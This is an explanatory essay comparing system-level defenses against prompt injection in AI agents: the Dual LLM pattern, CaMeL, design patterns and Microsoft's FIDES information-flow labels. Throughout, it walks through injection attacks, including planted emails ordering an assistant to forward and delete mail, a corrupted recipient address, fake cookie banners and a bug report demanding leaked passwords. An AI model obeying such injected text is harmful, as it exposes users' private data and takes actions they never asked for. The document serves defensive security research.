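# FIDES compared with CaMeL, the Dual LLM pattern and other system-level defenses for AI agents

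## Prompt injection and Willison's Dual LLM pattern

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), introduces FIDES, a security design for AI agents. These agents are programs in which a language model works on a task by calling tools such as a mailbox search or a bank transfer. FIDES attaches labels to the data an agent handles, recording how trustworthy the data is and who may read it, and an ordinary program checks the labels before the agent acts. It is one of several system-level defenses, which are protections in the software around the model that hold even if an attacker fools the model. The software developer Simon Willison sketched an early one, the Dual LLM (large language model) pattern, in April 2023. Google DeepMind's CaMeL followed in March 2025, and in June 2025 researchers from several companies and institutes published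 a catalogue of design patterns with the same purpose.

### The agent loop and its weakness

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program around it and lists the available tools and their arguments in the prompt. The model then either replies to the user or requests a tool call. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) gives the example of a model that writes "action:search_email" with the search terms in brackets. The surrounding program scans the output for that pattern, runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt.

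Costa and colleagues describe the agents of 2025 in much the same way. On each pass through the loop, the program sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the model requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and repeats the loop until the model writes a final reply. The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next. In a basic agent, the planner passes everything to the model and carries out whatever call the model returns.

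The problem starts when the program appends the result, because it joins all the messages into one string. It marks each message with a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but the model predicts the next fragment of text from the whole string. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and can sometimes get the database to run them. Developers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because nothing inside them separates data from instructions, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely.

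The role markers help less than one might expect. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models infer the source of a passage largely from its style (summarised in Willison, 2026). When they reworded hostile text to look less like the model's own reasoning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, although both versions would have meant the same thing to a human reader.

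Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in data that an agent will read, and the model follows them. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, considered a prototype voice assistant that could search its owner's email and send replies. Suppose a stranger who knows only the owner's email address sends a message telling the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent emails to the stranger, then delete those emails and the message itself. When the owner asks for a summary of new mail, the model requests the new messages and the program fetches them, which puts the stranger's text in the same conversation as the owner's request. On the next pass, the model may write the summary, or it may request a call to forward the emails. The program will run that call because it is well formed and the assistant has permission to send mail. Over a few more passes,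 the model can have the forwarded emails and the stranger's message deleted.

A similar attack was possible in Superhuman, a commercial email product, as recently as January 2026. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) reports that a request to summarise recent mail could trigger an injection that sent the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial and medical ones, to an attacker's Google Form. The company has since fixed the fault.

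### Probabilistic and deterministic defenses

Microsoft (2025) sorts countermeasures into two kinds. A probabilistic defense makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not catch every instance. A deterministic defense is a design choice that guarantees a particular attack will fail, even though the system contains a model that behaves unpredictably.

Most of the defenses available when FIDES appeared were probabilistic. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over anything in the data, and they add warnings to the prompt. In Microsoft's Spotlighting technique, for instance, the program puts delimiters around outside text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it in base64, and the prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything in that form. Developers also use filters. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier that checks incoming text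 for known types of injection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that examines each tool call of a coding agent and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

One example of a deterministic defense is Microsoft's response to a report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. He had shown that injected text could make the model put data in the web address of an image, which leaks the data as soon as the user's software loads the image. Microsoft blocked this route, so the data no longer leaves even if an attacker fools the model into writing the address.

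Willison objects to filters because attackers choose their attempts. In 2023 he wrote that many filters were 95% effective and that an adversary would find the remaining 5%. In *Prompt injection* (2025), he wrote that "99% is a failing grade" in application security. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reported that attacks adapted to each defense had bypassed twelve recent defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time.

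Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models with no added defense. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants had an easier job than real attackers would, because they saw the agent's conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. But real attackers can easily make many attempts, and if each email had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 200 emails would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success.

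Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Willison reports a July 2026 test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the tool-call classifier running. He accepts that the laboratories' training appears to make injections much harder, but he would still not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a run of failed attacks doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker will fail. The statistics partly support him, since zero successes in 720 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and that limit applies only to attacks resembling those in the test.

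The argument for system-level defenses has changed somewhat since 2023. It could once rest on how easily any model gave way to prompt injection. With the best models of 2026, it rests more on the kind of assurance a user needs. A measured attack success rate, however low, describes only past attackers, so Costa and colleagues have a fair point when they say that probabilistic defenses give no strong assurance and that critical applications, such as those in banking and medicine, require deterministic guarantees.

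The usual stopgap is to ask the user to approve each risky action, but this works badly. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He also describes an Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers, in which only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared among ordinary requests.

Microsoft acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to detect prompt injections deterministically. System-level designs therefore assume that some injections will succeed, and they limit what a compromised model can do.

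### Two models and a controller

Willison published the Dual LLM pattern on 25 April 2023. He assumed that developers could not fix the models and asked what kind of assistant they could still build responsibly. He reasoned that a model that reads untrusted text must not be able to take harmful actions. If the text might also mix with private data, the model must not produce outbound links or images, and it may call only services that will not leak what they receive. Those rules alone would forbid most of what people want from an assistant, so he split the work between two models, with a conventional program between them.

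The privileged model is the core of the assistant. It takes instructions from the user and has access to tools, so it can send email or change a calendar, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes that text and has no tools, and Willison expects it "to go rogue at any moment". The controller, which is regular software with no language model in it, sits between the two models. It exchanges messages with the user, runs the tools, and stores each piece of untrusted text in a named variable, giving the privileged model only the variable's name.

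Willison illustrates the pattern with a request to summarise the latest email. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which outputs an instruction to fetch the email and store it in a variable called $VAR1. The controller does this and reports back only that $VAR1 now exists. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to run the prompt "Summarize this: $VAR1" on the quarantined model. The controller replaces $VAR1 with the actual email, sends the prompt to the quarantined model, stores the answer as $VAR2 and reports that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display a short heading followed by $VAR2. The controller replaces $VAR2 with the actual summary only when it displays the text on the user's screen.

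Now suppose that the email comes from the stranger and contains the order to forward the owner's mail. The quarantined model reads the order and may well follow it, but this model can only write text. If it writes a forwarding command, the command is stored in $VAR2 and displayed as an odd-looking summary. The privileged model can forward mail, but it has read only the owner's request and two variable names. It chose to fetch, summarise and display the email without seeing any of its text, so the email could not add a step. The stranger can still spoil the summary, because the pattern does not ensure that the quarantined model's output is true or complete.

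Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model's task is to sort text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it to the privileged model. An assistant could then act on whether an email is "urgent" or "not urgent". An attacker might cause the wrong label to be chosen, but could not use it to send a new instruction, because the developer wrote the labels in advance. The exception does not cover free text, even if a second model has rewritten it. Willison warns that an injection can make a model repeat the attack in its own output, so developers who chain models together must treat all output after the first contact with untrusted text as contaminated.

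### The limits Willison stated

Willison called the result "pretty bad". Building an assistant this way takes much more work, and he worried that one mistake in a later feature could let untrusted text reach the privileged model and waste that effort. He also expected a worse experience for users. For example, an assistant can copy action items from a colleague's email into a to-do list, because the steps are the same whatever the email contains. But it cannot carry out arbitrary requests in the email, because the privileged model would have to read them to choose the right tools. FIDES borrows the pattern's use of variables but hides data from its planner only when reading it would restrict the planner's later tool calls.

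The Dual LLM pattern is also vulnerable to social engineering. It treats whatever the user types as trustworthy, so an attacker can bypass its protections by persuading the user to paste in hostile text. An attacker can also trick the user into pasting private data elsewhere. Willison imagines an injection that makes the quarantined model encode its entire prompt, including private data, as meaningless-looking characters, then tell the user to paste them into a certain website in return for a funny picture of a monkey. The controller would display this message unchanged. Willison generally distrusts AI filters, but he thought one might be useful for warning users about suspicious copy-and-paste requests. It could be overcautious, since a false alarm would do little harm.

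In April 2025, Willison added a note about a flaw that CaMeL fixes. An attacker who cannot change the sequence of actions may still corrupt the values in the variables, such as the address on an outgoing email.

Willison's post contains no measurements, and the researchers who took up his idea needed a way to compare protection with lost usefulness. Most of their figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a task with an attacker's goal. After each run, fixed programs check the agent's output and the simulated accounts. The results are used to calculate the agent's utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks it completes when nobody is attacking, and the attack success rate, which is the share of security cases in which the attacker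 achieves that goal.

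## CaMeL and the design-patterns paper: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL starts from an attack that works on a Dual LLM assistant even though the attacker cannot change any step of its plan. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) retells the example from the CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

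The privileged model plans the job without reading the notes, so nothing in them can add a step. The plan is to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model reads the notes, and if an attacker has added a line giving a different address for Bob, it may return that address. The controller then sends the document to the attacker. A false document name could likewise make the assistant send the wrong file.

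Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code to agents that operate a computer through its screen. They distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. An agent has control-flow integrity if the planner alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. It has data-flow security if untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values used to evaluate those conditions. The Dual LLM pattern provides only control-flow integrity.

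### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL keeps the two models, but its privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool runs. For the Bob request, the program might look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=Email)
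document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The tools and the quarantined model all appear as Python functions. The third line specifies the type of answer, so a paragraph of instructions would fail the type check. The attacker's address would still pass because it is a valid email address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. CaMeL's developers chose a restricted version of Python because language models already write Python well, and they built their own interpreter to apply extra rules. It parses the program into a tree of operations and runs them, tracking which values derive from which others. In this example, the name and the address both derive from the notes, so the interpreter treats them as untrusted too.

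CaMeL stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". Its capabilities are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it, so they closely resemble the labels in FIDES. In computer security, "capability" also has an older meaning, a token that lets a program do something. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use the older sense for their own system and describe CaMeL as tracking taint on data.

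Before the interpreter makes a tool call, it runs the policy for that tool, a Python function that uses the arguments and their tags to determine whether the call may go ahead. In a similar example of Willison's, the program may always fetch the latest email, but it may send email only to a trusted recipient. If the address isn't already trusted under the user's policies, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

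A policy can also compare the recipient with the people allowed to read the attachment. Foerster and colleagues point out that this check keeps a confidential document from an unauthorised recipient even when the quarantined model took the address from text containing an injection. The check works without detecting the injection because it depends only on the tags and the recipient.

Bob's real address comes from the same notes as the attacker's would, so the two carry the same tags. The system will therefore interrupt a legitimate request just as it would an attack, unless the user's policies already allow Bob's address or list him as a reader of the document.

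The division of labour also helps protect privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model receives the user's request but none of the tool results. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a smaller quarantined model may be good enough. Willison notes that it could run on the user's own machine.

### What the program can foresee

A CaMeL program can contain conditions and loops. If the notes contain no address for Bob, the program can look in the user's contacts, provided the privileged model included this step when it wrote the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-author Ilia Shumailov also worked on CaMeL, states that untrusted data may affect which of the existing branches runs but cannot introduce a new one. The privileged model cannot read the notes, so it cannot revise the program if Bob wanted something unexpected.

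This restriction was mild on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for the benchmark averaged about 52 lines, with 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. About four-fifths of the branches depended only on values internal to the plan, so the model rarely had to predict the state of the external environment.

Screens are much harder to predict. A web page may or may not show a cookie banner, and a click may fail. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate screens, the model had to plan for these possibilities without seeing the screen. Its programs grew to an average of 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. An attacker can try to influence any branch that depends on the screen, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake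 cookie banner. The program included a step for dismissing such banners, so the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

Some tasks do not fit into a program written in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final answer is correct for all possible data. CaMeL can complete some data-dependent tasks, because the privileged model can write a program that lists the alternatives and chooses between them based on the data. It cannot complete a task whose steps are written in the untrusted data, such as carrying out everything due today on a to-do list that could contain anything. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of separating planning from data, and better planning seems unlikely to remove it.

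### CaMeL's results and costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. That figure comes from the first version of the CaMeL paper (March 2025), and a later revision changed it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

Security should not be blamed for all of the third of tasks that CaMeL fails, since undefended agents fail some tasks too. Policies are also only one reason for failure. In experiments for *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds a check of CaMeL's programs before they run, 22 of the 97 tasks failed because the program did not do what the user wanted. The score also depends on the set-up. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted run of CaMeL's released code completed only 29 of 97 tasks.

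The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Its main reservation is that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Even for AgentDojo's four simulated environments, CaMeL has 28 policies by *CaMeLoT*'s count. The additional check could settle 22 of them from the program alone, but the other six depend on information that exists only while the program is running.

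Tallam and Miller, who work for a security vendor and propose extensions to CaMeL, predict that a company with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits centrally. This is plausible, given how large organisations tend to manage access permissions.

Foerster and colleagues add that no automatic method exists for deriving the policies. Most users cannot judge which permissions are risky, and they differ in what they are willing to share. Foerster and colleagues conclude that a specially trained model would have to help set the policies, and they accept that it might get some wrong. The system would still enforce the policies deterministically, including any wrong ones.

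Approval requests are the other drawback that the CaMeL paper acknowledges. Strict policies produce more requests, which makes users more likely to approve them carelessly, while loose policies let more attacks through. Tallam and Miller suggest grading actions by risk. The agent could read open data after a basic check of its source, moving a file within the user's own environment might need a quick confirmation, and a bank transfer would need approval through more than one channel. The proposal sounds sensible, but they did not test it on CaMeL.

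CaMeL also has no proof that its tracking is complete. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports leaks in the tracking and notes that the CaMeL paper calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. The protection doesn't automatically extend to groups of agents either. Peters-Gill and colleagues got an injection through three connected CaMeL agents running without policies. The injection got through because one agent pasted a database summary into the next agent's instructions, where it counted as a trusted request.

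### The design-patterns paper

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., June 2025) places CaMeL and the Dual LLM pattern in a catalogue of six designs. The paper's 14 contributors (listed in Willison, 2025) include Edoardo Debenedetti, Daniel Fabian and Florian Tramèr, who had also worked on CaMeL, and Andrew Paverd, who had worked on FIDES. The catalogue is therefore partly the designers' account of their own field, and it is based on ten case studies rather than benchmark runs.

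Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defenses depend on current language models. They therefore ask what useful agents developers can build today if they give up some generality.

The design-patterns paper proposes a single principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its design must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with harmful side effects on the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the input must not lead the agent to call tools that could corrupt data or reveal secrets. The agent's output must also be safe to pass on, so it should not contain text that could manipulate an agent later or a link that leaks data.

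The action-selector pattern applies the principle most strictly. The model translates a request into one or more predefined actions and never sees the results. A customer-service bot, for example, might link customers to their last order or to the password settings. Injected text in the results cannot affect the model, but the bot can do only what its developers listed.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. It may see the results of those calls, but they cannot change which calls it makes. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", and the plan is to read today's calendar and then write an email to John's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or redirect the email, but it can change the body of the email in any way the attacker likes. John might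 receive an invented appointment, or a message in the user's name asking him to approve something.

John's address is safe only because it was already in the plan. In the Bob example, the address had to come from the notes, so fixing the sequence of calls did not protect it. The pattern therefore protects more when the model can fill in more of the arguments before it reads the data. In one of the case studies, a file-organising assistant commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

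The map-reduce pattern gives each untrusted document to a separate model with no dangerous tools, then combines the answers. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, each model gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether its file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done that anyway by submitting a fake invoice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' fourth design is the Dual LLM pattern, and they treat map-reduce as a special case of it. Their fifth, code-then-execute, takes the Dual LLM pattern "to its limit" by having the model write a program. CaMeL is their example. For the schedule request, the program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries and emails the result to John, but the attacker can still alter the text of the email.

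CaMeL's policies add protection beyond the pattern alone, but they would not fully solve this problem. A policy could stop the program from sending John calendar entries that he is not allowed to read, but it would let the invented appointment through because he is allowed to read it. A stricter policy could block any email whose text derives from untrusted calendar entries, but then the user could not send the schedule at all.

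The context-minimization pattern deals with hostile text in the user's own prompt, which the other designs mostly treat as trusted. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The system then deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply, so the instruction about the discount is no longer there to influence the quote.

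The email and calendar assistant is the case study closest to the work that CaMeL and FIDES are meant for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect such an assistant to lose little usefulness by planning in advance, because the content of a message should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. A fixed plan can even handle a request to tell one's regular collaborators about a vacation, if it can loop over a list of recipients that isn't known when the plan is made.

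Replying to an email with the information its sender wants is harder. If the sender is an attacker, hidden instructions in the email could make the assistant search for other sensitive material and encode it in the reply as non-printing characters, which even a careful user might miss when approving the draft. A CaMeL policy on permitted readers could block that reply, because the attacker had no right to read the emails used to write it. It would also block many honest replies, because people often ask for information from emails they have never seen.

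## FIDES: labels that follow the data, and a planner that may look

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, so its planner chooses each action after the previous one has run. The actions allowed at each step depend on the labels of the data the planner has seen so far.

Costa and colleagues published the FIDES paper in May 2025 and revised it that September. Its nine authors are listed almost alphabetically, so Costa's name coming first doesn't mean the work is mainly his.

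### How labels combine

Each piece of data carries an integrity label, either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label. The confidentiality label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or it can be the set of people who may read the data. For an email, that set is the sender and the recipients in Costa and colleagues' design. The system prompt and the user's request normally start out trusted and public.

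A label can cover a whole tool result or a single field. Labeling fields separately matters for email because mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but anyone can write anything in the body.

When the agent derives new data from old, the program gives the new data the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as every source's label. Trusted data combined with untrusted data gives untrusted data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. This operation is called the join and written ⊔, so if z comes from x and y, then label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y).

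Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 post by the FIDES team, gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see the figures, has emailed to ask about them. If the agent writes a reply after reading both emails, the reply's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would be a permitted reader and the agent could send the reply.

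The rule is crude for language models. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a prompt influenced the output, so FIDES gives the output the join of the labels of everything in the conversation. One untrusted email makes all the planner's later output untrusted, even if the model ignored that email. Costa and colleagues mention a finer method, which finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, but they left it out for simplicity.

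### Two policies

Before each tool call, the program checks the labels against the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The trusted-action policy, for consequential actions, permits a call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The permitted-reader policy, for tools that send data, permits a call only if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

The permitted-reader policy doesn't prevent prompt injection. A fooled agent could still send a message that the user never wanted, but only to people entitled to read its contents. The trusted-action policy on its own lets the agent send confidential data to an outsider as long as no untrusted data influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user meant it. A developer can require both policies for a tool, or accept a call that satisfies either.

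In their AgentDojo experiments, Costa and colleagues allowed calls to most messaging tools, including email, if they satisfied either policy. They also loosened the trusted-action policy to check the decision to make a call but not the labels of its arguments. Under those rules, the attack on Bob's address from the CaMeL paper would apparently work. The planner would decide to send the document without having read the meeting notes, so the call would count as trusted, and nothing would check the attacker's address inside it.

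FIDES can enforce a stricter rule. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted message text. This rule would stop the attack but, as in CaMeL, would also block the legitimate request. The guarantee for an agent therefore depends heavily on which version of the policy its developer picks.

### What the planner sees

If the planner read every tool result, the trusted-action policy would block most useful work as soon as the planner opened an email. The Dual LLM pattern avoids this by keeping all untrusted text away from the planner. In FIDES, the program compares the label of each field in a result with the label of the planner's conversation so far, and hides the field in a variable only if showing it would raise the conversation's label.

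Suppose that the planner asks for a list of emails. It gets the list with the trusted fields in plain view and a variable name in place of each untrusted one. If its context is already untrusted, it sees the untrusted fields as well, because hiding them would no longer protect anything. (In the experiments only integrity labels caused hiding, and the policies alone dealt with confidentiality.)

As in the Dual LLM pattern, the planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. If it forwards three emails to a colleague on Slack this way, their text keeps its untrusted label, but the decision to send them is still trusted because nothing in the emails influenced it.

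When a task needs a model to read the text, the planner can use a tool called query_llm, which sends a question and some variables to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. The answer inherits the labels of the data used to produce it. As in Willison's pattern, an injection can still corrupt the answer.

The planner can also call a tool named inspect, which adds a variable's contents to the planner's conversation. This taints the planner's context, so the policies restrict its later calls.

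### Letting small answers through

Costa and colleagues propose a middle course between hiding everything from the planner and letting it read everything, which is to limit how much information an answer can hold. The planner can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to pick from a fixed list, and the program enforces this while the model generates its answer. A yes-or-no answer holds at most one bit and a choice among n options holds at most log₂ n bits, while free text has no such limit.

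Willison had already allowed fixed categories as an exception. Costa and colleagues add the type of the answer to its label and order the types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no to a fixed list to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but refuse an untrusted paragraph. They reason that an attacker who controls a single bit can hardly fit an instruction into it.

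The argument is sound for one answer but weaker for many. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label does not show how many answers the planner has read, even though twenty answers can carry twenty bits. This probably matters little for injection, since the planner wrote the questions and will treat the replies as answers rather than as instructions. It matters more for secrets, because an agent that keeps asking yes-or-no questions about a confidential number can eventually work it out. A policy would need a separate counter to prevent that. Costa and colleagues left enforced answer types out of the planner they tested because they found them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

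### A meeting request

The clearest example of using small answers is a task from the FIDES paper. The user asks the agent to read the top three emails, check whether any contain a meeting request, and create the calendar event if so.

A basic planner reads the emails, finds a request to meet Alice and Charlie on Friday at 3 pm, and calls the calendar tool with those details. The call is correct, but the trusted-action policy blocks it because the planner chose it after reading untrusted text, and the program cannot distinguish it from a call caused by an injection.

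With FIDES, the planner fetches the emails and receives them as variables. It queries the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer on whether they contain a meeting request, and inspects the answer. If it is yes, the planner uses the quarantined model to extract the details and passes the variable holding them to the calendar tool. Strictly speaking, the planner's context is now untrusted, because it includes one bit derived from the emails. The developer therefore needs a policy that permits both a single yes-or-no answer in the planner's context and untrusted event details.

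An attacker can still get a false meeting into the calendar by making the quarantined model answer yes and supply invented details, but the attacker could have asked for that meeting in an ordinary email. The attacker cannot make this planner forward the mailbox, because no text from the emails reaches the planner.

A plan fixed in advance can handle the same request with a single condition. In the notation of the earlier CaMeL example, it might look like this:

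```
emails = read_emails(3)
if ask_quarantined("Does anyone ask for a meeting?", emails, type=bool):
    event = ask_quarantined("What are the details?", emails, type=Event)
    create_event(event)
```

The two systems do nearly the same thing here. CaMeL's model writes the condition before the emails arrive, while the FIDES planner waits for the answer and then decides what to do. Waiting is useful when there are too many possible continuations to write out beforehand, but it gains little for a task with one foreseeable branch. Costa and colleagues classify the task as data-dependent, but CaMeL can complete it.

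### A to-do list

The situation is different when the data contains the instructions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Costa and several others from the FIDES team, gives the example of a harmless but untrusted email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential tool call.

CaMeL cannot plan for such a list, whereas a FIDES planner can inspect the email and get the instructions. But inspecting the email makes the planner's context untrusted, so the trusted-action policy blocks all ten calls. If the developer has set the system to ask the user instead of blocking, the user gets ten approval requests.

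Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES to reduce this burden. When Prudentia inspects the variable, it can ask the user to endorse the email, or vouch for it as trusted. The program then relabels the email, and the ten calls go ahead after one question. However, a user who overlooks an injection in the email endorses the injection too. Prudentia keeps individual approvals for confidentiality, because whether the agent may share something private usually depends on the particular call.

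So letting the planner read untrusted data isn't enough for FIDES to complete the to-do list unaided. It helps most when the remaining steps are harmless. If a document tells the agent to look something up and report back to the user, the planner can read the document and finish the task even though its context is now tainted, because none of its remaining calls requires a trusted context. It can also still send messages that the permitted-reader policy allows.

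### A common misdescription

The FIDES planner may inspect the full text of a hidden variable, though doing so taints its context. Later papers often leave out this option and present the planner as never able to see a hidden value. Foerster and colleagues write that the planner cannot see the contents of its variables. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a paper on guardrails for groups of agents, uses a baseline version of FIDES that gives the planner opaque references, with yes-or-no or fixed-choice answers for branching. Kolluri and colleagues, however, describe the inspection option explicitly.

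The mistake is easy to make because the FIDES paper also defines a simpler variable-passing planner, which cannot read its variables and must halt if it needs to. Costa and colleagues tested it alongside FIDES, and the common description fits it well. Microsoft's product version adds to the confusion. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that, by default, the software hides every untrusted tool result and the main model "never reads" the attacker's text. Developers can switch this off.

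The same post works through an attack with hiding switched off. The agent reads a bug report on a public code repository, and the report contains an order to open a file of passwords and publish it as a comment. The model opens the file, which the policy allows. The file is private, so the conversation is now both untrusted and private. Because comments are public, the program blocks the comment, and the passwords don't leak even though the model followed the injected order.

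A planner that never sees untrusted data is safe from injected instructions even without policies, because the instructions never reach it. Once a FIDES planner has inspected free text, an injection may well control it, and only the policies limit the damage. Foerster and colleagues left out the policies when they adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to computer screens. Their version still preserves control-flow integrity because its planner never sees untrusted data, but FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it would not without policies.

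### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled agent loop can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that if the agent's actions stay the same, changing the secrets in its stored data doesn't change anything an outsider can observe. Formally, let g be the effect on the stored data of a sequence of tool calls that the agent actually made. If two versions of the data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must agree on everything public.

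The guarantee applies only if the actions stay the same. Suppose an agent reads a confidential message about a merger and contacts a particular law firm only if the merger is going ahead. The request to the firm may contain nothing from the message, but anyone who sees that the agent made contact can infer that the merger is going ahead. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover this leak because it compares only what the same actions do to different data, and here the secret affected which actions the agent took. The proof also leaves out timing and the size of network packets, and it treats the language model as a deterministic function.

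A stricter property, non-interference, would also rule out the law-firm leak. Under it, secrets must not affect anything public, including the choice of actions. Costa and colleagues rejected it because, after any tool call that might read a secret, an agent would have to give up every tool that might write somewhere public. An assistant that had opened one confidential email could not update even an unrelated public web page for the rest of the task. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones, made the same compromise.

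That seems a reasonable choice for an office assistant, where most of the damage would come from sending the wrong text to the wrong person. It would be a poor choice where a single yes or no is valuable, as with the merger. The proof also depends on the labels being correct. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its addresses, although somebody may have shared it more widely. A document wrongly labelled as trusted can also steer the agent without violating any policy.

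### The LLMbda criticisms

Garby and colleagues, whose LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents, raise objections to both CaMeL and FIDES.

Their objection to CaMeL is that its tracking is incomplete. CaMeL is designed to track the indirect flows that FIDES ignores. For example, if a program sends an email only when a secret meets some condition, the interpreter treats the sending as dependent on the secret. But it misses some cases in which a secret prevents a step from happening. CaMeL also reruns programs that fail, and it does not track the code that handles the reruns, so information can leak a little at a time over many attempts. Although CaMeL is designed to track more flows than FIDES, it has no soundness theorem, so less has been proved about it.

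FIDES has a theorem, but Garby and colleagues argue that its deliberate relaxations are hard to audit. It does not track secrets through the agent's choice of actions, and it can let small answers past a policy. They consider each decision defensible. The trouble is that somebody examining a particular run cannot tell whether a value got through as a harmless exception or as a real leak. They also note that explicit secrecy is weakest in systems where data can become program code, because leaks through the choice of actions can be efficient there. (Their introduction credits FIDES with a non-interference theorem. The FIDES paper proves only explicit secrecy, as they say themselves in their discussion of related work.)

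Their last complaint is that both systems build the split between a planner and a quarantined model into the architecture. This fairly describes the FIDES theorem, which covers one fixed loop with any set of tools and does not extend to agents that write and run their own programs. It describes the FIDES planner less well, because the planner can decide for each variable whether to inspect the contents or stay isolated from them.

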